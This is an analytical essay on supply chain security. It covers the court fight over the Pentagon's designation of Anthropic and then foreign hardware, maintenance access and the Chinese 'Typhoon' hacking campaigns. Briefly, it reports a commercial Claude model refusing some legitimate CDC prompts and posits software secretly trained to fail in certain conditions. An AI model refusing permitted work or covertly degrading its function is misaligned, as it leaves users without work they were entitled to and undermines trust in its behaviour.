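Anthropic had less success in the D.C. Circuit, which declined in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

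On September 25 the court upheld the designation in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow," according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Under those definitions, a company can pose a supply chain risk by openly building limits into its own product. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions," but they wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

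In response to the evidence about remote access, the majority reasoned that even without a kill switch, Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." On this view, the supplier gains access through its ordinary development work. The court also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" with the company without examining every contractor's use of Claude.

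Anthropic's other claims also failed. The Pentagon had skipped advance notice, citing urgency. Anthropic (2026) said in its court brief that it did not receive the determination, dated March 3, until March 19. The majority held that any error was harmless because the company had since been able to respond and Hegseth had turned it down in June. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it advocated AI regulation.

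Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the verbs around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

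The "otherwise" clause in the Secure Networks Act raises the same problem of interpretation, and here the text partly supports both sides. "Maliciously" qualifies only one verb in the list, which suggests that Congress did not require malice for the rest. Congress had also written "adversary" and "subvert" in the earlier law and chose broader words in 2018. On the other hand, the majority's dictionary meanings cover much normal business. Under those meanings, a software company that limits how many people can use its program has controlled the program's design so as to decline to allow something. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that Congress's statements about the law point to a different kind of threat.

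The difference in definitions apparently decided almost all of the statutory question. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had argued much the same in early September, when it called the two designations distinct agency actions. But the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted, which the difference between "subvert" and "manipulate" can't explain. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit found a contract dispute.

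On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also objected to the lack of advance notice. On November 20, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request still appeared pending then, and the second designation remained in force.

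### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's reply

The Pentagon has a serious argument that does not involve sabotage. Commanders plan operations around their tools and need to know that those tools will perform any lawful task. No army would want artillery from a maker that kept a say in which lawful targets it could hit. An AI supplier has even more influence, because training affects which tasks a model will perform, and a military that rejects new versions will fall behind. A unit might discover in the middle of an operation that a new version refuses a task the old one performed.

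Two episodes made the Pentagon's worry more concrete. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. In combat, even a short delay could be fatal. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny connects this to press reports that the company had raised concerns about its technology's role in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised the question of whether Anthropic would disable its software.

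Another argument, based on democratic accountability, is that voters can remove the officials who decide how the military uses its lawful powers but have no such control over a software company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to the "operational uncertainty" that follows when a vendor the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. Not renewing Anthropic's contract might not remove that uncertainty, because other contractors build Claude into what they sell to the Pentagon.

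Anthropic replies that the Pentagon knew about the limits and had long worked under them. The company says it never tried to restrict particular operations as they arose. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the use its executive had asked about. The limits are contract terms that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. If the military broke them, the company could complain or perhaps sue, but the deployed model would keep working. If a later version performed worse, the Pentagon's testers could reject it and keep the old one while they looked for a replacement.

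The company can also argue that if Claude makes too many mistakes to control weapons on its own, deleting a sentence from the contract won't make it more reliable. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin's order notes that ordinary procurement rules also appear to offer ways to deal with risky subcontractors, and the memo never explained why those would not be enough.

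The Pentagon's argument is a good reason not to buy Claude, and nobody in the case disputed its right to stop buying it. The argument is a weaker reason for a designation meant for supply chain risks. The point about subcontractors comes closest to justifying the designation, since a buyer can't easily avoid a component inside someone else's product. But the Pentagon could have told its contractors which uses it needed and asked them to show that their products allowed those uses. The D.C. Circuit did not require it to try this first. Anthropic's reply is also incomplete, because the absence of a kill switch protects the version the military already has but doesn't guarantee access to the next one, which the Pentagon will want.

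### Sabotage, unreliable performance and refusal of terms

The label "supply chain risk" combined three fears that need different evidence: sabotage through a planted backdoor, unpredictable model behavior, and Anthropic's refusal of contract terms. Signing the contract on February 27 would have resolved only the third. Yet Hegseth had threatened the designation only if the company did not agree, and on March 4, after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

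The evidence for sabotage was very thin. In the order, Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic had interfered with military operations or planned to. The Pentagon's directive allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, which might reflect the practical difficulty of replacing it but is hard to reconcile with a fear of sudden sabotage. In April the White House was discussing further collaboration on Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. Lin also thought that the threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation, because the threat treated the company as essential. That is right if the government feared sabotage, since it makes little sense to compel a suspected saboteur to supply more software. It is less convincing if the government feared refusal, because a buyer who badly needs a product has more reason to worry about a seller who sets limits.

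Unreliable performance is a problem with AI models. At the oral argument in May, Katsas said of Claude, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," and Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was not using the model made for government. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. But in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its concern about reliability therefore applied equally to every supplier, and was a reason to test all their models and keep a backup.

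Of the three, only the refusal of terms clearly happened, and it affected only two kinds of use, at least under the terms Anthropic was offering. To assess the harm, officials would need to identify which lawful missions those two limits would prevent, whether Claude could perform them reliably, and how long switching to another model would take. The four-page memo contains a general warning about operational risk instead of that analysis.

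### Does a threat require hostile intent?

In foreign-investment review, a threat requires both intent and capability, so a supplier that intends no harm is not a threat. The D.C. Circuit majority reasonably objects that serious harm does not require hostile intent. If software will not work during a battle, the soldiers are in the same danger whether its maker is malicious or principled.

Intent still matters for estimating how likely a harm is. A hostile supplier looks for ways to cause damage and tries again when one fails, while a supplier with a public list of limits is fairly predictable. Officials therefore need to consider intent, even if the statute does not require them to prove it.

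Concealment may matter more than hostility or good intentions in the choice of remedy. Suppose two companies sell navigation software for military drones, and both object to flights over hospitals. One writes the restriction into its contract. The other secretly trains its software to fail near hospitals. Neither company is hostile. The first company's customer can negotiate or buy elsewhere before any drone takes off, but the second company's customer may find out only when a drone crashes. A test based on hostility alone could exclude both companies, while the D.C. Circuit majority's test could cover both. Lin and Henderson both stressed covert or deceptive conduct, which would make only the second company a supply chain risk.

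A supplier's open refusal can still be dangerous if the buyer depends on that supplier. A shortage of substitutes would be evidence of such dependence, but in the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from."

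## Access to classified and military systems

Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon partly because it never explained how Anthropic could access a model that was already running on military systems. People who warn about foreign parts in classified computers and weapons often don't explain how the manufacturer could access those parts once they are in use. Foreign manufacture alone doesn't enable a chip to harm a classified system.

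### Four conditions for a compromise

To threaten a classified or military system, a foreign-made component has to get into the system and have a function the buyer doesn't want, such as copying files or shutting down. Something has to trigger that function, whether a radio signal, a preset date or a technician typing a command. The function then has to send information to someone outside or make the system fail.

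Spying is harder than sabotage in one respect, because a spy has to get the information out. A chip that shuts down a radar on a preset date needs no contact with the outside world. A badly made part can fail from ordinary heat and vibration without anyone having planned it. *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities from China in U.S. Federal Information and Communications Technology* (Beeny, 2018), which a congressional advisory commission requested, treats both espionage and causing a product to fail as reasons someone might modify it.

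Military buyers have three main defenses. They keep secret networks separate from the internet, vet their suppliers, and inspect what they buy.

| Condition | Isolated network | Vetted suppliers | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component gets in | No help if staff install it themselves | Keeps out known bad sources, but may miss parts that dealers have resold | Catches many fakes if someone tests every batch |
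| It has an unwanted function | No help | Makes tampering less likely, but can miss a bribed employee or an intercepted delivery | Finds crude changes, but can miss a small hidden circuit |
| Something triggers it | Blocks commands from the internet, but not timers or insiders | Helps if the buyer also vets maintenance staff | Little help if the function stays dormant during tests |
| It leaks data or causes a failure | Blocks the easiest way out, but does not prevent failure | Little help once the part is in place | Monitoring may reveal a leak, but often too late to prevent a failure |

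Isolating a system from outside networks works best against spying, but people can still carry malware into it. Two attacks reached isolated systems this way without requiring help from the maker of the computers. In 2008, someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East, and spying software spread to both classified and unclassified networks, as Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn disclosed two years later. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems were not on the internet.

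Vetting depends on suppliers giving reviewers clear answers. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) describes a review of a large Microsoft cloud product that federal agencies use. Microsoft had not fully explained how it protects sensitive information as it moves between servers, and the government approved the product even though the reviewers could not vouch for its security. If reviewers can't get clear answers from one of the government's biggest American suppliers, they will probably do no better with a small chip dealer several contracts removed from them.

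Simple parts are easier to clear by inspection than complex ones. A modern processor has billions of transistors, and a hidden circuit could stay idle through every test if it responds only to an input that the testers never try. *Securing the Electronic Hardware Supply Chain*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that a trusted laboratory could approve a passive component (one that does not process signals) from an untrusted source, even for a critical system, but that an untrusted source might never be acceptable for active components.

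In the clearest known case of imported equipment compromising secret communications, the United States was the attacker. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, as the Washington Post reported in 2020. They rigged many of the machines to produce codes they could break. Customers installed the machines in their own secret networks and sent messages that American listening posts could pick up. Keeping the machines off the internet would not have helped, because the weakness needed no trigger and the customers transmitted the messages themselves. Checking only the country of manufacture would not have revealed the American role either, since that country was neutral Switzerland.

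### Counterfeit parts

Counterfeits are the best evidence that unwanted parts get into American weapons. A year-long investigation by the Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronic parts, involving more than a million parts. Committee staff followed well over 100 of the cases back through the supply chain and traced more than 70 percent of the suspect parts in those cases to China. Britain and Canada came next, in some instances because dealers there had resold Chinese parts.

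The parts got into military systems because buyers didn't know where they came from. Those in filters for the Navy's SH-60B helicopters changed hands five times before a Raytheon subcontractor bought them. Neither Raytheon nor the Pentagon knew that the parts had originally come from a company in Shenzhen. Testing was also easy to cheat. A Chinese supplier picked 18 memory chips for an American distributor to test, and after they passed, it sold the distributor more than ten thousand. The defense contractor L-3, which bought the chips, had rules that let it accept them without further independent tests.

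*DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes a test in which GAO, Congress's auditor, ordered military-grade parts from sellers on internet purchasing platforms. None of the 16 parts it received was legitimate. The sample was too small and too selective to show how common fakes were in weapons.

The committee warned that parts could fail, though its examples describe possible failures rather than missions that went wrong. It found suspect devices in the mission computers of THAAD, a missile defense system. The Missile Defense Agency said that if the devices had failed, the missile itself would probably have failed too. The Navy said that if the helicopter filters had failed, night missions and attacks with Hellfire missiles would have been compromised.

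The committee's witnesses described counterfeiting as a business. They told of sidewalks in China covered with components from discarded electronics, and of factories of 10,000 to 15,000 people set up for counterfeiting. Someone who sells an old chip as new wants it to pass inspection and has no reason to add a spying circuit. None of the committee's eight conclusions mentions a function planted in a chip.

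An intelligence service could still use the same dealers. The Air Force said one Shenzhen company had supplied about 84,000 suspect parts to the military supply chain, some in assemblies for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. But a spy who sold doctored chips through a string of brokers would have trouble predicting which machines they would end up in. This route therefore seems better suited to causing scattered failures than to stealing secrets from a chosen computer.

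A ban on Chinese parts would do little about counterfeits by itself, because the sellers already lie about what the parts are. Buyers would do more by purchasing from the original maker or an authorized dealer, choosing the samples for testing themselves, and sharing reports of fakes. When the committee investigated, contractors and agencies had filed only 271 reports in the government's shared database over two years. The committee also wanted contractors to pay for their own failures to detect counterfeits, to give them a reason to look.

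### Engineers in China on Pentagon systems

People can also provide access to these systems. In July 2025 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department required people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft worked around this rule with "digital escorts," Americans with security clearances who entered commands for engineers abroad.

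When a system needed work, an engineer in China took the job through an online ticket, and an escort in the United States joined the engineer on a video call. The engineer briefly described the task, such as a firewall change or a bug fix, and sent commands, which the escort copied into the government's cloud. At one contractor, about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these interactions each month. The contractor advertised a job starting at $18 an hour that required a clearance but listed technical skills as only preferred. One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

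These systems were unclassified but held the most sensitive data below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations. According to Fox News, the Pentagon's technology agency said escorts worked "in select unclassified environments."

The arrangement came close to meeting all four conditions. The engineers already had a way in, could write a harmful function whenever they wanted, and could get an unwitting escort to trigger it. On a cloud system, they might also have found a way to send data out. The evidence establishes a serious vulnerability, but ProPublica did not report any attack through the escort system and acknowledged that it is hard to know whether one ever took place.

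Microsoft answered that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems and that an internal process checked requests for safety. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort model, said that audit logs and other controls left minimal risk. Matthew Erickson, a former engineer who worked on the model, thought someone could disrupt only a limited range of systems. But he said that escorts "would have no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. Logs could help investigators reconstruct such an attack afterward, but the escort would not have known to stop it.

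Cost explains much of Microsoft's reliance on foreign engineers to maintain Pentagon systems. Indy Crowley, who presented Microsoft's plans to federal officials, said that the Pentagon had raised the possibility of hiring Americans to do the maintenance directly. Microsoft considered this too expensive. The vetting process did not catch the problem. ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Pentagon, and it did not mention China-based operations or foreign engineers.

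Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on the Pentagon's cloud within days of the first report. In August, Hegseth ordered an outside audit and an investigation into, among other things, whether the engineers "put anything in the code that we didn't know about," ProPublica reported. New Pentagon rules issued in September allow only personnel from "non-adversarial countries," require escorts to understand the technology they supervise, and make companies log each command and the nationality of the people involved, according to ProPublica. In December, Congress passed a law barring anyone based in China or another adversarial country from the Pentagon's cloud systems, as Dudley and Burke (2025) reported in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*.

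The rules on escorts and logs may matter as much as the ban on Chinese staff. Microsoft also had engineers in India and the European Union working on the Pentagon's cloud, and a criminal or foreign spy could bribe one of them or steal a password. A rule against foreign-made equipment would not have applied to this arrangement, since the supplier was American and the risk came from its maintenance staff.

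### Supermicro and the evidence for planted chips

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on server circuit boards from Supermicro, a California company. Such a chip would have been a true backdoor. According to SiliconANGLE (2018), Bloomberg reported that investigators hired by Amazon had found a chip not much bigger than a grain of rice that was not in the board's original design. Bloomberg quoted an official who said almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple and government contractors.

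Apple said it had never found malicious chips in any server, and Amazon and Supermicro also issued detailed denials. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had "no reason to doubt" the companies, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said much the same, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. Bloomberg stood by its reporting. Dorning, also of Bloomberg, cited national security officials who said that the FBI had examined the matter in a counterintelligence investigation, but the FBI declined to comment. In 2021 Bloomberg alleged that the Pentagon had found Supermicro servers on its unclassified networks sending data to China, and Supermicro disputed that too.

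The companies had a commercial reason to deny the story, but the two government agencies did not. An FBI investigation would show only that agents took a suspicion seriously. The weakest part of Bloomberg's case is the lack of physical evidence. Supermicro's customers had many of its boards and good reason to examine them, but nobody has publicly produced one with the alleged chip. An outside firm that Supermicro hired to test its boards also reported finding nothing.

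Even so, many experts thought a chip like the one Bloomberg described was technically feasible, SecurityWeek reported. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe American intelligence staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installing surveillance tools in it. This required access to the packages but not control of the factory.

No one has publicly confirmed that a foreign-made component carried a planted function into a classified American system. The lack of a confirmed case offers only limited reassurance, because a government that found such a component would have good reason to keep the discovery secret. Officials may therefore be right to exclude untrusted chips from the most sensitive systems without waiting for a proven case, though they can't cite Supermicro as one.

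### The Chinese alloy in the F-35

In August 2022 the Pentagon learned that every F-35 fighter jet might contain a banned Chinese samarium-cobalt alloy. The alloy was in a magnet in a Honeywell machine that helps start the engine and supplies air for cooling. The War Zone's *F-35 Deliveries Halted After Chinese Alloy Discovered In Key Component* traces it to a fifth-tier supplier, several contracts removed from Lockheed Martin, which builds the plane. Workers in the United States had magnetized the alloy. The part had been in the design since 2003, and Aviation Week's *Revelation of Chinese Magnet Supplier Triggers F-35 Delivery Crisis* reported that all 850 jets delivered by then contained the Chinese alloy.

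Using the alloy broke a law on "specialty metals," which restricts where makers of major weapons can get certain metals. By early September the Pentagon had stopped accepting new jets. Anyone who heard only that America's most advanced fighter contained a Chinese part might well have imagined a spying device.

The magnet was in the aircraft, but it met none of the other conditions for spying. It had no circuit, memory or software in which someone could hide a function, so there was nothing to trigger and no way to send data. The F-35 program office said the magnet "does not transmit information" and posed no performance, quality, safety or security risk. A poor alloy could in principle weaken in the heat and cause a breakdown, but engineers can test for that.

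The Pentagon's actions support this reading. On October 8 its acquisition chief, William LaPlante, issued a waiver for 126 jets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With Pentagon Waiver, Deliveries Resume of New F-35s With Chinese Magnets*. Jets already in service kept their magnets. Officials would be very unlikely to leave the magnets in hundreds of fighters if they suspected them of being listening devices.

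The danger was that the United States would depend on China for the alloy, and China might refuse to sell it when the United States needed more aircraft. That dependence looks modest for this magnet, because Honeywell found another source within weeks, but it looks more serious across military programs. The Department of Defense's *Restrictions on Specialty Metals* lists six waivers since 2009, all but one of them for samarium-cobalt magnets, in programs that include the F-16 and two types of missile. In April 2025 China imposed export controls on seven rare earth elements, including samarium. In January 2026 S&P Global reported that Chinese licensing still limited exports to American and allied military users.

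The case has some bearing on access because a Chinese chip might go unnoticed in a fighter jet, as the Chinese alloy in the magnet did for 19 years. The sourcing rule at least made contractors check their parts. The magnet is fair evidence that the Pentagon could not trace its parts, but not that anyone tampered with them.

If a part might be used for spying, the Pentagon should remove it from every aircraft. If the problem is dependence on a foreign supplier, it makes more sense to keep flying the aircraft while finding a second supplier and building up stocks. *New executive order tightens defense supply chain waiver rules* (Renshaw, 2026) reports that a July 2026 executive order aims to make it harder for defense contractors to buy critical minerals and other materials from prohibited foreign suppliers. Stricter waiver rules could push contractors to find other sources, but refusing a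 waiver in 2022 would have kept new fighters on the ground because of a magnet that officials considered harmless.

### From classified systems to the open market

A product that is too dangerous for the Pentagon is not necessarily too dangerous for everyone, because it may be used where it has no contact with classified systems. A bakery's router, for example, cannot leak classified information that never passes through it. If the concern is about classified networks, the government can refuse to install the router there, and banning it from bakeries would not make those networks any safer.

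Whether a device is dangerous depends on where people use it. A security camera set to upload its pictures to a foreign server may be nearly harmless on a closed military network, where the pictures can't reach the server, but quite harmful in a home.

The argument is stronger when an ordinary product gives an attacker a route to something sensitive. An official may work from home or discuss work near a device with a microphone. A contractor may keep aircraft designs on an office network, and a trucking company's schedule may reveal where the Army is sending ammunition. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that an adversary whose hacking fails may turn to suppliers, investments or insiders instead.

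Several attacks have used these routes. The hackers who stole personal data on more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for security clearances, began with a government contractor. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into senior officials' cloud mailboxes and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. In 2014 the Senate Armed Services Committee reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into contractors for the military's Transportation Command at least 20 times in one year. The command knew of only two of these intrusions.

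However, in none of the three attacks are the attackers known to have got in through a component rigged by a foreign maker. A federal review attributed the 2023 theft to security lapses at Microsoft. The attacks are good evidence that contractors and officials' accounts need better protection, but little evidence about whether a consumer product's country of origin matters. Hackers have also used home and office routers to reach other targets, which is a separate argument for restrictions and does not depend on who owns the router.

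Even where attackers could plausibly reach classified systems through officials' home routers, a general ban would affect far more households than necessary. Roughly four million Americans have security clearances. If each lived in a separate household, they would account for about 3 percent of the country's roughly 130 million households. The government could give each of them a $100 approved router for about $400 million in total, and could require contractors to use approved equipment as a condition of their contracts. Section 889 already places a similar condition on contractors for a few Chinese brands.

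A broader ban is easier to defend when the government cannot tell which buyers could expose classified or military systems. Thousands of small firms make parts for weapons, and some may not know where those parts end up. A list of cleared employees' homes would also be valuable to foreign spies. Officials who make this argument should be able to explain why rules for contractors and cleared staff would miss too many of the people at risk, and how the banned product would give an attacker access that its replacement would not.

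## Spying and sabotage through civilian equipment

Most of the equipment that carries phone calls, electricity and water belongs to private companies and households that hold no state secrets. A foreign government could still do serious harm by using it to listen to calls, track people's movements or cut off power during a war. Some of the defenses that protect classified systems won't work for this equipment. For example, a phone company can't disconnect its network from the outside world because it has to connect its customers' calls.

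### Three routes into a civilian network

One method is for the maker to plant a backdoor in the equipment. In September 2024, thousands of pagers carried by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded at almost the same moment. Israeli agents had hidden explosives in the batteries and sold the pagers through front companies under a Taiwanese brand name. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put pagers through airport security scanners beforehand and noticed nothing suspicious.

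A maker can also misuse its ability to update or manage a product remotely. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority in Oslo, drove an electric bus from the Chinese company Yutong into a mine to test it away from outside signals. Ruter found that Yutong could reach the bus's battery and power controls over a mobile connection meant for updates and diagnostics, and could in theory disable the bus. Ruter didn't report any misuse, and Yutong hadn't hidden the connection. Many vehicle makers offer remote updates. An inspection can find such a connection, but it can't determine whether the maker would ever use it to do harm.

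The remaining route is through an accidental flaw. An outsider finds a programming mistake, or reads about one that the owner hasn't fixed, and uses it to take over the device.

The risk of a planted backdoor depends heavily on who the maker is, although a bribed employee or someone who intercepts a shipment could also plant one. The risk from remote management depends on who controls the maker's servers, and sometimes hackers do. In 2020 Russian hackers inserted malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, a Texas software company, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The risk from accidental flaws depends on how carefully the maker writes software, how long it supplies fixes, and whether owners install them, not on the maker's loyalty.

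The routes sometimes overlap. A maker could leave a deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake. China also requires suppliers to report new flaws to the government, so a supplier's location may matter even when a flaw is accidental.

### The Typhoon campaigns

Microsoft gives hacking groups linked to the Chinese state names ending in "Typhoon." Much of the public evidence about attacks on American civilian networks concerns three of these groups.

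| Campaign | Who was hit | Equipment | Weakness | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon | US communications, energy, transportation and water organizations | Mostly Cisco and Netgear routers for concealment; Fortinet, Ivanti, Netgear, Citrix and Cisco devices for entry | Routers too old for security patches; known and newly discovered flaws | Hundreds of US routers in the network disrupted in 2023 |
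| Flax Typhoon | Companies, universities, agencies, telecoms and media in the US, Taiwan and elsewhere | Routers, cameras, video recorders and storage devices of many brands | Known flaws, often in products still receiving support | Over 260,000 devices in June 2024, about 126,000 of them in the US |
| Salt Typhoon | Telecoms, and government, transportation, lodging and military networks | Large routers and security devices, including Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks | Publicly known flaws | At least 600 organizations notified, some 80 countries targeted |

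The hacking group Volt Typhoon infected home and small-office routers with a program called KV Botnet and sent its traffic through them to hide the traffic's Chinese origin, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* (January 2024). In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted the program from the routers and blocked their contact with the hackers. Restarting a router undid the block and left the router open to infection again.

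The group broke into its real targets by other means, described in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, published in February 2024 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA and the FBI. The hackers first studied an organization's network and staff. They then exploited a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a firewall, and looked for an administrator's password. With that password, they could log in like an employee and copy the database of everyone's scrambled passwords, which they probably unscrambled on their own computers. Then they looked for a way from the office network to the machines that run pumps, power equipment or cooling. In one confirmed case, they reached a control system and were in a position to move to another.

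After that, the group mostly waited. CISA reported signs that it had kept access to some networks for at least five years and returned to steal new passwords. In one case it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing for sabotage in a future crisis, because its targets and behavior didn't fit ordinary spying. That intent is inferred, and the advisory gives evidence of preparation but not of an actual blackout. Still, it is hard to think of a better explanation for why someone would spend years maintaining access to a water utility and take little except passwords.

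The 2023 takedown did not stop Volt Typhoon. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) describes a system that researchers at the American telecom company Lumen call Silent Train. The hackers link a few hijacked devices into a chain, use it for about four hours on average, and take it apart. They can build a new one in under two minutes, so the FBI has no single network to take down, and there is no meaningful count of the devices involved. The researchers have notified hundreds of victims. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected.

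Lumen's Black Lotus Labs' *Silent Train* (2026) emphasizes the group's interest in central management software, which lets one administrator control many devices. A hacker who takes over this software gains much the same power over a customer's equipment as a disloyal maker would have, even if the actual maker is trustworthy.

Flax Typhoon's network was far larger than the one the FBI disrupted in 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China*, a publicly traded Beijing company, Integrity Technology Group, ran the network and gave customers an online application for controlling the infected devices, which included a menu of attacks. The FBI's *People's Republic of China-Linked Actors Compromise Routers and IoT Devices* (2024) reports records of more than 1.2 million devices that the company had compromised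 at some point, including over 385,000 in the United States. Six EU countries had a combined total of more than 65,000 compromised devices, according to Help Net Security's *Compromised everyday devices power Chinese cyber espionage operations* (2026).

Many of the infected devices were probably still receiving support from their makers, so replacing old devices would not have been enough against this network. The FBI listed flaws in products from American, Taiwanese, Japanese and Latvian companies, among others. The hackers used some of those flaws to add devices to the network and others to attack further victims, so the list doesn't show which brands made up most of the network. About 2,600 of the infected devices were in China itself.

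To collect information, the Salt Typhoon hackers broke into the large routers at the center of phone and internet companies' networks. They then changed the routers' settings to copy passing traffic or send it out through hidden tunnels. *'Salt Typhoon' Chinese hacking campaign spreads to hundreds of firms* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the hackers obtained more than a million call records and targeted the calls and texts of more than 100 Americans, including Donald Trump. They also got into a system for court-authorized wiretaps, which American law requires phone companies to enable. Chinese officials denied involvement.

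The NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025) reported that the group had "considerable success" with publicly known flaws, including a 2018 Cisco flaw, and reported no use of previously unknown ones. The number of devices is less clear than the number of victims. The security company Recorded Future reported in early 2025 that the group had tried to exploit more than 1,000 Cisco devices over about two months. According to Defense One (2025), the FBI's figure of 600 refers to organizations whose systems had interested the group, not all of which were necessarily breached.

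Most hacking groups linked to China now use networks of hijacked devices, according to *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in nine other countries. Russia's military intelligence service has also used such a network, which the US Justice Department disrupted in January 2024. It consisted of hundreds of small-office routers, mostly made by the American company Ubiquiti, whose owners had never changed the default passwords.

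### What the campaigns reveal about planted backdoors

The three campaigns are strong evidence that foreign governments exploit flaws in equipment on a large scale, including in American brands. None is confirmed to have involved a maker planting a backdoor or sending a malicious update. The campaigns therefore support banning a supplier only if there is reason to think the replacement would have fewer flaws or better support.

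But they do not show that there are no planted backdoors. The agencies were investigating break-ins by outsiders, and the NSA called the hackers' means of first entry a "critical information gap." A government with a backdoor might also save it for a war, since using it once could expose it. And the biggest American phone companies had bought little or no Huawei equipment for their main networks, partly because of government pressure. Chinese hackers attacked Cisco routers there because those were the routers they found. A defender of the restrictions on Huawei could reasonably say that they forced China to use a harder method.

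But getting in this way doesn't seem to have been very hard. If attackers can still get into a phone company's network through seven-year-old flaws, a government has less reason to order one of its exporters to plant a backdoor and risk the exporter's foreign sales if someone finds it.

The brand lists are weak evidence about particular companies. Kapko names TP-Link alongside Cisco, Netgear, Fortinet and others among the brands in Silent Train. To tell whether TP-Link devices are unusually risky, an investigator would need to know how many devices of each brand were hijacked and how many are in use. If a brand accounts for 30 percent of all routers and 30 percent of hijacked routers, its routers are hijacked at the average rate.

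Chinese control may matter more when a company runs the networks that carry traffic. A House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecom companies had kept equipment, data center space and connections in the United States despite earlier crackdowns. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This is suggestive, but carriers handle huge amounts of traffic without knowing its contents. Evidence that a company's staff helped the hackers or ignored warnings about them would be much stronger.

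### Britain and Huawei

Britain spent a decade examining Huawei's equipment before it banned the company from its 5G mobile networks. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation center in Banbury under an agreement with the government. Huawei paid for the center and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. From 2014 a board led by British officials reported on the center's work each year.

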